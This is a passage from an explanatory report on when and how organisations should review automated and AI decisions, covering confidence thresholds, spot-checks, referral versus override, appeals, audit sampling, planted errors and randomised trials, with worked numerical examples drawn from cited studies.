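| Item description | $4 | 74% |

An amount read with 95% confidence should go to a reviewer, because a check reduces the expected loss from $20 to $5. A description read with 80% confidence should not, because a check would raise the expected loss from $0.80 to $1.04. A company that used a single 90% threshold for both fields would make the wrong decision each time, accepting the amount unchecked and sending the description to a reviewer. A field is never worth checking if an error in it costs less than about $1.01.

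A less accurate reviewer should see fewer cases. If 6% of fields were still wrong after a check, the threshold for amounts would fall to 93.75%, and the amount read with 95% confidence would go through unchecked.

The rule treats *e* as a constant, which suits a reviewer who decides each case afresh, but a quick reviewer leaves more errors behind when the machine's decisions are worse. For a two-option decision, *e* is (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) + *q* × *f*. Substituting this into the rule gives the earlier break-even error rate, applied to a single case instead of the system's average. If the reviewer's time costs nothing, the reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate should see only decisions with less than a 95.2% chance of being right.

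A review that would do harm if applied to every decision can help if it is limited to the least certain ones. Suppose that 110 of the 200 errors in 10,000 decisions are among the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence. If the reviewer checks only those 1,000 and every objection overturns the decision, the review corrects 66 decisions and spoils about 27. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, whereas checking all 10,000 would raise it to 3.74%. These figures depend on the reviewer doing as well on doubtful cases as on the others, which may be optimistic, since doubtful cases are often hard for people too.

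### When the system's confidence is wrong

These thresholds assume calibrated confidence, meaning that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

When a system is overconfident, reviewers who check only its low-confidence answers can miss most of its errors. *Beveridge* (2026) describes a family of AI models built to make decisions with calibrated probabilities. On support requests, which were outside its training, one of the models gave at least 80% confidence to 98.8% of its answers, and 88.3% of those were right. If reviewers checked only answers below 80% confidence, they would see 12 of every 1,000 answers and miss about 116 wrong ones. General-purpose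 language models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers, so no threshold could separate the right answers among these from the wrong ones.

An underconfident system wastes reviewers' time. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classifies surface defects on industrial products sent a case to a person whenever its confidence was below 90%. It sent 237 of 270 test cases, of which it had misclassified only two. Both errors were among the 14 cases with less than 60% confidence. The system was right about all 223 cases between 60% and 90%, although its average confidence in them was only 80%. Its confidence scores ranked the cases well but were too low. Still, two errors are too few to justify lowering the threshold to 60%.

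If an organisation can review a fixed share of cases, only the ranking of cases matters in choosing which to review. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied an accounting platform where bookkeepers check an AI model's classification of each transaction. They trained a second model on the platform's logs to predict whether a bookkeeper would leave the classification unchanged, then compared two ways of choosing the 20% of transactions to review.

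| How the platform picks transactions | Share of needed corrections left unreviewed |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence of the original model | 36.3% |
| Lowest prediction of the second model | 29.1% |

The second model came close to the limit. Bookkeepers would have corrected about 26% of all transactions, so a 20% sample would have missed about 23% of the corrections even with a perfect ranking.

The second model probably did better because it used more information, although Sinha and Pandey credit the improvement to calibration. When they recalibrated the original model's confidence, its ability to identify which transactions needed correcting hardly changed. An organisation with a fixed review budget should therefore look for facts that predict errors before adjusting confidence scores.

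A system's overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors it makes with high confidence. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two classifiers that each get three of four cases right and rank the cases equally well. One gives its wrong answer with 70% confidence and the other with 80%. If only decisions below 75% confidence were reviewed, the first error would go to a reviewer but the second would not.

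### Spot-checks of confident decisions

An organisation that reviews only doubtful decisions never finds out whether the confident ones are right. If the system becomes overconfident about a new kind of case, the number of reviews may fall, which would look like an improvement.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, solve this with random spot-checks. Their simplest method reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold then moves with the results:

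- An error among the doubtful decisions lowers the threshold slightly.
- An error in a spot-check raises it a lot, because it stands for many errors that nobody saw. With spot-checks of 5%, it stands for about 20.

If the organisation wants at most 10% of errors to escape review, an error found in a 5% spot-check moves the review threshold 170 times as far as an error found among the doubtful decisions. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the target, however badly calibrated the system's confidence is. Better confidence estimates only reduce the number of reviews.

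The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 5% spot-checks, its margin is at least 20 divided by the expected number of errors, or 2 percentage points after 1,000 errors and 20 points after 100. A system that errs in 2% of cases makes 1,000 errors in 50,000 decisions. The method also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If 10% of errors are not reviewed and reviewers correct only 60% of the rest, 46% of all errors remain uncorrected.

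Auditing too few transactions can increase the total number that people have to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a rule that lets software clear transactions without a person only after random audits have supplied enough evidence that this is safe. On one set of transactions, people reviewed 27.0% of the total, including the audits, when 5% were audited at random. They reviewed 23.2% when the audit rate was 10%, and 37.6% when it was 30%. On two other sets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything because the evidence never became strong enough.

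### Referral instead of override

An objection is useless unless it leads to an effective response. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that an objection saved.

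When the usual reviewer overrides the decisions they object to, the error rate rises from 2% to 3.74%, but referring those decisions for a full review can lower it. Suppose the full review corrects 90% of the wrong decisions it receives and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, the quick reviewer objects to 414, or 4.1%. Of these, 120 are wrong, and the full review corrects 108 of them. The other 294 are right, and the full review makes about six of them wrong. This leaves 98 wrong decisions, or 0.98%, made up of the 80 that the quick reviewer passed, the 12 that the full review missed and the six that it made wrong.

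| Arrangement | Error rate | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2.00% | 0 |
| Quick review, override on objection | 3.74% | 0 |
| Full review of every decision | 2.16% | 10,000 |
| Quick review, referral on objection | 0.98% | 414 |

The full reviewer alone would also make things slightly worse, because a 2% false-alarm rate would overturn 196 of the 9,800 right decisions. Together, the two reviewers halve the machine's errors. If a quick review takes one minute and a full one takes 30, the referral arrangement needs about 374 hours, compared with 5,000 for a full review of every decision.

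In general, if the full review has catch rate *s*₂ and false-alarm rate *f*₂, and every justified objection leads to the right answer,

error rate after referral = *p*(1 − *s* × *s*₂) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *f*₂

The break-even error rate falls from 4.8% to 0.11%, because a decision is now overturned only if both reviewers object.

Most of the remaining errors are ones that the quick reviewer passed, so a stricter quick reviewer would help more than a better full review, which would help little. If the quick reviewer caught 80% of errors and objected to 10% of right decisions, the error rate after referral would fall to 0.76%, but this would require 726 more full reviews. If objections overrode decisions directly, the same strictness would raise the error rate to 10.2%. An organisation that switches from overrides to referrals should therefore tell its quick reviewers to object more readily.

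### When both reviewers make the same mistakes

The 0.98% depends on the two reviewers erring independently. In particular, the full reviewer must be no more likely to object to a right decision when the quick reviewer has already objected to it. That is often doubtful, because a correct but unusual claim may look wrong to both reviewers, and the full reviewer may take the first objection as evidence that the decision is wrong.

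In the next table, the full reviewer has the same overall rates, but more of their false alarms fall on cases that the quick reviewer also wrongly questioned.

| Quick reviewer's false alarms that the full reviewer repeats | Spoils | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 6 | 0.98% |
| 10% | 29 | 1.21% |
| 20% | 59 | 1.51% |
| 37% | 108 | 2.00% |
| 67% (the most possible) | 196 | 2.88% |

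Referral still helps if the full reviewer repeats a moderate share of the quick reviewer's false alarms, but not if that share exceeds 37%. Overlap in the errors they catch lowers the error rate, which would drop by 0.12 points in every row if the full reviewer caught all 120 of the errors that the quick reviewer spotted, instead of 108.

A full reviewer is less likely to repeat the quick reviewer's mistakes if they see different evidence and don't know that the quick reviewer objected. To hide the objection, the organisation has to include some decisions in the full reviewer's queue that nobody objected to. These could be the same decisions it picks for spot-checks.

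When a radiologist objects to a breast screening result, some clinics recall the woman for more tests, and others first refer the case to a consensus meeting. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening X-rays that two radiologists read without seeing each other's verdicts. The clinics recalled a woman if either radiologist objected. The second radiologist added 612 recalls, which found 82 more cancers and caused 530 false alarms. In the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston describe a clinic that sends disagreements to a consensus meeting first. The clinic recalled 312 of the 815 women discussed, and 40 of those recalled had cancer. The other 503 women avoided a recall, but the benefit to them depends on how many had a cancer that was dismissed at the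 meeting.

### Stated evidence and second signatures

An easier way to restrain reviewers is to let them override the machine only if they can point to something in the file that contradicts it. Lonkar proposes that reviewers of financial documents see the exact text and its place on the page, and record a reason whenever they confirm, correct or escalate a reading. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on reviewers.

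If such a rule removed four fifths of the usual reviewer's false alarms and a quarter of the justified objections, the catch rate would drop to 45% and the false-alarm rate to 0.6%. Direct overrides would repair 90 decisions and spoil 59, so the error rate would fall to 1.69%. The rule would do harm if it mainly blocked objections from experienced reviewers who can see that a decision is wrong before they can say why. It would also do little to restrain an AI reviewer that can invent a plausible reason for any objection, unless somebody checks the reason against the file.

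A second signature works like a referral if the person signing examines the case. If they always sign, the error rate stays at 3.74%. If they refuse half of the overrides at random, it falls to 2.87%, which is still worse than no review, because random refusals block overrides that correct errors at the same rate as overrides that introduce them.

The child-welfare hotline required a supervisor's approval for some overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues were particularly surprised by how often staff departed from wrong scores despite this requirement. The requirement didn't stop staff from disagreeing with the machine, but there was no comparison group to show how many more overrides they would have made without it.

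### Overrides in one direction only

Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, propose letting people overturn an algorithm's denials but not its approvals. They accept that most human overrides are mistakes, but overturning a denial produces data that the algorithm would otherwise lack. If a parole board releases someone whom the algorithm would have kept in prison, it learns whether that person reoffends. It loses that information when it overturns an approval and keeps someone in prison.

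Without review, an algorithm can go on making the same mistake. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes how a lender's model may keep rejecting a group of applicants, who then never enter the model's training data, so the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid their loans.

Copus and colleagues used data on parole, credit and law school admissions to simulate overriding denials. In all three settings, the overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the newly generated data. The researchers add that the reform should be politically feasible because the public most wants human oversight of denials.

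The value of the data lowers the earlier threshold for an override. If a repair saves *A*, a spoil costs *B* and each overturned denial yields data worth *D*, an override is worthwhile when the chance that the denial is wrong exceeds (*B* − *D*) / (*A* + *B*). With *A* and *B* both at $1,000 and *D* at $200, the threshold falls from 50% to 40%. A reviewer whose objections are right 29% of the time would still do net harm.

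Real overrides may also provide less useful training data than simulated ones. A loan officer may approve rejected applicants who make a good impression in person. If the data don't record that impression, the algorithm may come to rate everyone with the same income and debts as a good risk. Chien and colleagues consider approving some applicants at random, which avoids this problem but is harder to defend to the people who bear the losses.

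Lending offers a separate argument for the one-way rule. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a policy that flags a model's uncertain predictions for a human lender. It identifies turning an approval into a denial as the most troubling kind of override, because such overrides may fall mostly on groups the policy is meant to protect. It also cites evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups, which also weakens the case for letting lenders overturn denials.

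The rule suits decisions where a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval, as in the benefits office. In the pharmacy, the software's dangerous mistake is to clear an unsafe prescription, so the reviewer needs to be able to block it.

### Appeals

An organisation can also let the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed. They often have information that the machine lacks, such as that a document is missing from the file, and they have a reason to look closely. Staff then review only the decisions that somebody disputes.

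But an appeals process catches a wrong decision only if the person harmed appeals. *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*, an online case study, reports that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, appealed 11.5% of insurers' refusals to authorise treatment in advance. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about 115 appeals and 93 reversals.

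We can't infer from the high success rate how many of the other 885 refusals were wrong. If the people who accepted them had equally good cases, about 714 were wrong, and appeals corrected only about one wrong refusal in nine. If only people with good cases appealed, almost none of the 885 were wrong. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available, because patients may send new documents with the appeal.

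People may fail to appeal because they are ill, don't know that they can, or would spend more on the appeal than they could recover. If they are also the people whose unusual circumstances the machine handles badly, appeals will miss the worst errors. People also don't appeal mistakes in their own favour, so appeals don't catch wrong approvals. An organisation that relies on appeals should also send a random sample of unappealed denials to a full review.

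### Checking parts of an assessment

Some decisions combine several judgements, and a reviewer may not need to check all of them. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts of an AI system's assessment a person should check when there is time for only a few. In the simplest version of their model, where the final score is a weighted sum,

value of checking one part = weight² × variance of the person's judgement that the AI's assessment can't predict

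In an invented example, a person can check a paper's novelty or its clarity. The value of each check is the squared weight of the quality times the variance in the person's judgment that the AI can't predict. Novelty has a weight of 2 and a variance of 0.04, so checking it has a value of 0.16. Clarity has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so checking it has a value of 0.04. The person should check novelty, even though the AI predicts their judgment of clarity less accurately.

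Tan and colleagues tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI models rated ten aspects of each paper, and the aim was to predict the human reviewers' average score. Asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model fitted to its ten ratings was off by about 0.7, and adding the human reviewers' judgement of one well-chosen aspect cut the error to below 0.55. With the two GPT models, two or three human judgements were enough to match predictions from all ten. With the less accurate Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took four or five.

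The aspects the rules picked most often were the strength of the evidence and the originality of the work. Picking the aspects where the AI was expected to disagree most with people gave worse predictions, because some of those aspects hardly affected the score. Using the same aspects for every paper worked better than choosing them separately for each, because there was too little data to learn a more elaborate rule.

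Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from complete reviews, so no reviewer in this study checked only part of a paper. The same reviewers had also given the scores, and matching those scores isn't the same as judging the papers correctly. The saving in effort may also be much smaller than the 70–80% reduction in human information suggests, because a reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge whether its evidence is strong.

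## How can an organisation measure what its reviews are worth?

The rules for choosing cases and handling objections depend on the machine's error rate *p*, the reviewer's catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Few organisations know these figures. Most know only how often their reviewers override the machine.

A low override rate, like a low number of objections, can mean either that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer misses most of its errors. But if the organisation knows that the machine made 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer overrode only 10, the reviewer caught at most 5% of the errors, because the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends reading the override and error rates together, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing at all. That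 is a little harsh, since a careful reviewer may also override nothing if the files give no grounds for objecting.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviews are valuable either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates and the time spent on reviews, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Of the usual reviewer's 414 overrides, 294 are mistakes. The rate of agreement between reviewer and machine is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same faults.

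### Auditing the overrides

To find out more, someone has to establish the right answer in a sample of cases:

1. Log the machine's decision, the reviewer's decision and the time spent on every case.
2. Draw a random sample of overrides and another of passed decisions, and mix them.
3. Give each file to an auditor with enough time and information to decide it properly, but hide both earlier decisions.
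4. Compare the auditor's answer with the machine's and the reviewer's.

An auditor who knows that a senior colleague made the override may be reluctant to call it wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of oversight of clinical AI systems, hid from annotators which system had made a decision and which kind of oversight it had received. Annotators first judged whether the original decision contained an error, using the evidence available at the time. They could also write their own correction before seeing one drafted by a model. In a pilot, all 10 annotators rated the same 50 errors, which measures how far experts agree on the truth.

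A review changes the outcome only when the reviewer overrides the automated decision, so the auditor needs to check only overrides to find out whether reviews raised accuracy. Suppose the auditor checks 100 of the 414 overrides and finds that 29 were right. The 95% confidence interval for the share that were right is 20% to 39%, well below the 50% that reviews must exceed to raise accuracy when there are two options and equal stakes. If each check takes 30 minutes, the audit takes 50 hours.

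The same sample can be used to estimate the value of the review when stakes are unequal. In the pharmacy, where a repair saves $2,000 and a spoil costs $50, this interval means the review saved between about $137,000 and $295,000 per 10,000 prescriptions, after paying the reviewer. The pharmacy can be confident the review is worth having without knowing how many dangerous prescriptions got through.

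### Auditing the decisions that passed

To estimate *p* and *s*, the organisation needs to know how many errors the reviewer missed, which it can learn only by checking a sample of the decisions the reviewer passed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the automated decision, to detect rubber-stamping.

The usual reviewer passes 9,586 decisions, 80 of them wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about eight errors. Suppose the auditor finds exactly eight, and also checks all 414 overrides and finds that 120 were right.

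| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all those passed | 77 | 33 to 150 |
| Error rate before review | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Catch rate | 61% | 44% to 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.0% | about 3.0% |

After 1,000 audits of passed decisions, which would take 500 hours, the organisation still couldn't tell whether its reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors or more than three quarters. Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many audits. The organisation could get the same precision with fewer audits by sampling more heavily from the passed decisions in which the machine had low confidence, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

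The sample also can't settle whether the reviewer misses the worst errors. If four of the 80 missed errors were disastrous, there would be a 64% chance that the sample included none of them.

Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If the auditor marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the sample of passed decisions will seem to contain 18 errors instead of 8, and the estimated catch rate will drop to about 41%. A second auditor should therefore check every decision that the first marks as wrong.

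An automatic answer key can also misjudge answers. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied an AI system that answers questions from databases. The benchmark's scoring rule accepted 54.2% of the system's answers. But the rule rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as 0.83 instead of 83%, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

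### How many clean audits justify dropping the review?

An organisation should stop checking when the machine's error rate is below *p*†, the threshold under which even the first moment of checking isn't worthwhile. It can't tell from the machine's benchmark score whether the error rate is that low, so it has to audit the machine's decisions on its own cases.

If the error rate is *p*†, the chance that *k* randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1 − *p*†)^*k*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *k* gives

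clean audits needed = ln 20 / −ln(1 − *p*†) ≈ 3 / *p*†

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**, because ln 20 is about 3. Lijo applies it to the decision to stop reviewing. In the earlier example, where *p*† is 0.85%, the organisation needs 352 error-free audits to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
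| 2% | 149 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good machines often fail this test. A machine whose true error rate is half of *p*† has only a 22% chance of passing the required audits without an error, and one whose rate is a tenth of *p*† has a 74% chance. The organisation can instead allow one error in about 560 audits, or two in about 740, but it should choose one of these plans in advance, because if it keeps extending the audit until the result looks good, it will approve bad machines too often.

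Quick reviews don't count as audits because reviewers can miss errors. If a reviewer catches only 20% of errors, it takes about 1,770 reviews that find no errors to give as much evidence of a low error rate as 352 audits that find none.

Lijo's experiment shows what the rule can save. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs in the experiment, checking every figure was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to rule out a rate that high, so the review could have been dropped. However, Lijo notes that counting the briefs as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs from the same set were always right or wrong together, the evidence would amount to 20 audits, and the error rate could be as high as 13.9%.

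Venkat and Anjali used an AI model to label answers as right or wrong, and two people working independently agreed with its labels on all ten answers they checked. By the same rule, a check this small can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to 26%.

The rule of three assumes a constant error rate, so the count must restart with each new version of the machine or new kind of case. The spot-checks that Gibbs and colleagues propose complement it because their guarantee holds even if the error rate drifts.

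### Planted errors

When natural errors are rare, an organisation can plant errors in cases it has already verified and see how many the reviewer catches. It then knows the correct decision in each case without an audit, but it must make sure no planted error takes effect.

Gan and Gan advise scoring false alarms as well as misses, and combine the two rates into the measure of skill *d* from the earlier bell-curve model:

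*d* = z(*s*) − z(*f*)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The usual reviewer, with a 60% catch rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, has a *d* of 2.13. The stricter quick reviewer in the referral example, with rates of 80% and 10%, has a *d* of 2.12, so the two are equally skilled and differ only in how readily they object.

The tests have to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give *d* a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 95% interval for the catch rate at that false-alarm rate is 31% to 69%. With 400 clean cases, it narrows to 38% to 62%. Adding clean cases helps this much because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the low false-alarm rate.

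The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to find than real ones. When Lijo planted another company's figure in a brief, the same number often appeared twice, which revealed the error. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors. On average, almost every system caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. Detection rates also varied by type of error. On astrophysics papers, one reviewer caught 53% of numerical errors but only 9% of citation errors.

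In Venkat and Anjali's study, checks by an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of the errors the researchers had planted in right answers. The system's overall score withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were wrong to begin with, though the figures aren't directly comparable because one describes particular checks and the other the whole score. The score also withheld 35.7% of the right answers, so withholding an answer had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 and was very weak evidence of an error.

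*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), another test with 100 planted errors, suggests a partial remedy, which is to weight each kind of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of real work. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. If an audit shows that 80% of the machine's real errors are subtle, the weighted rate is 42%, and with a 3% false-alarm rate the break-even error rate rises from 4.8% to 6.7%. Planting real errors from past audits would also help.

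Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how they behave. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting them partly to keep reviewers vigilant. If reviewers expect planted errors, the measured catch rate may be higher than their catch rate would be without the test.

### Randomly assigning cases to review

An audit of overrides misses any effect a review has on other people, such as developers who test the machine less carefully. To measure the whole effect, an organisation can send randomly chosen cases to a reviewer, let the machine decide the rest alone, and compare the error rates. But to measure the effect of carelessness by developers, it would have to randomise whole teams or systems, since the same developers' work affects both groups of cases.

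Comparing the periods before and after a review begins is much less reliable. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe unpublished before-and-after studies of courts that adopted a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Two found that judges released more people, with no corresponding change in missed court dates. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and a fourth found that they rose in the longer term.

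Random assignment takes many more audits than checking overrides, because most of the audited decisions are ones the reviewer would have left unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the usual reviewer raises the error rate from 2% to 3.74%, an organisation would have to audit about 1,440 cases in each group. Auditing about 40 overrides would give the same chance.

Lijo recommends auditing both groups blind, after the work is done. If the auditor misses the same share of errors in both groups, the audit understates the difference between them but can't create one where none exists. But an auditor who spots one kind of error better than another can create a false difference.

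The organisation can then divide what it spends on reviews by the number of errors they prevent, to find how harmful an error must be for the reviews to break even. In the referral example, the reviewers spent 374 hours to prevent 102 errors, so the reviews are worthwhile if an error is worse than losing about 3.7 hours of work. People who disagree about how bad an error is can still use this threshold.

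### When some outcomes are missing

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it can't count its wrong refusals. It can still measure how reviews change the number of wrong refusals by choosing at random which applications to review. In this invented example, a lender assigns 1,000 applicants to a group with reviews and 1,000 to a group without.

| | No review | Review |
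|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 672 | 665 |
| Approved and defaulted | 48 | 35 |
| Refused | 280 | 300 |

Because applicants were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would repay a loan if they got one. The reviewed group has seven fewer repaid loans, so the review caused about seven more wrong refusals. The reviewed group also has 13 fewer defaults, which are wrong approvals. Overall, the review prevented about six wrong decisions, although the lender never learns how many of its refusals were wrong in either group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. With this simple comparison, the lender would need about 140,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

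Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved that this method works and applied it to 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation, either cash bail or release without a deposit, in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

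Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% of cases but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The trial had fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

The researchers also wanted to know how the algorithm would do alone, but a judge had to make every decision. They could still compute the algorithm's recommendation for each case. If it matches the judge's decision, the two are equally right. If the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, that person's later behaviour shows which was right. The right decision is unknown only where the judge required bail and the algorithm recommended release. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, this happened in 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation. The researchers considered every possible outcome for such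 cases to calculate the best and worst that the algorithm could have done.

Even at its best, the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. In the bail study described earlier, most judges did worse than an algorithm, but that study compared them at equal release rates. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended bail in 36% of those 943 cases and the judge required it in 25%, so the algorithm's extra mistakes may partly reflect its greater strictness. The Dane County results are also interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

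An organisation that already lets a machine decide can compare the machine with its reviewers without using these bounds. It can randomly assign cases to the machine alone, to a person who doesn't see the machine's decision, or to a person who does.

### Choosing between reviewers with few audits

An organisation choosing between reviewers needs to check only the cases where their final answers differ. Bui and Mai turn this into an exact stopping rule, under which checking ends when no rival could overtake the leader, whatever the remaining checks show. Suppose two reviewers disagree on two of four questions. If checking the first disagreement shows that one reviewer was right and the other wrong, the second can at most produce a tie, so the organisation can choose the reviewer who was right after a single check.

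Tests of the rule used batches of 700 multiple-choice questions. In each test, the options were to keep one AI model's answers or to use those of one of three AI reviewers. The aim was to find an option within one percentage point of the best.

| How the auditor picks questions to check | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| At random | 599 |
| At random, disagreements first | 250 |
| Bui and Mai's method | 223 |

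Most of the saving comes from putting off the questions on which everyone agrees. On new questions, the options chosen by Bui and Mai's method were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for reviewers chosen by their individual accuracy. Options chosen after checking all 700 answers were right 80.0% of the time.

Finding the better reviewer doesn't show that either is good. Bui and Mai also compared two ways of producing 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity forecasts in Singapore. One published the figure that an AI model had quoted, and the other copied the latest result from the model's calculations. The two figures differed in only five reports, so only those five had to be checked to compare the methods. Both figures were wrong in all five, which means the two methods made the same number of errors.

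The researchers then recalculated the figures for all 48 reports. The two procedures agreed on 43, but only eight of those were right, and each procedure was wrong in 40 of its 48 reports. Checking three of the 43 agreements at random would have had a better than 99% chance of exposing at least one shared error.
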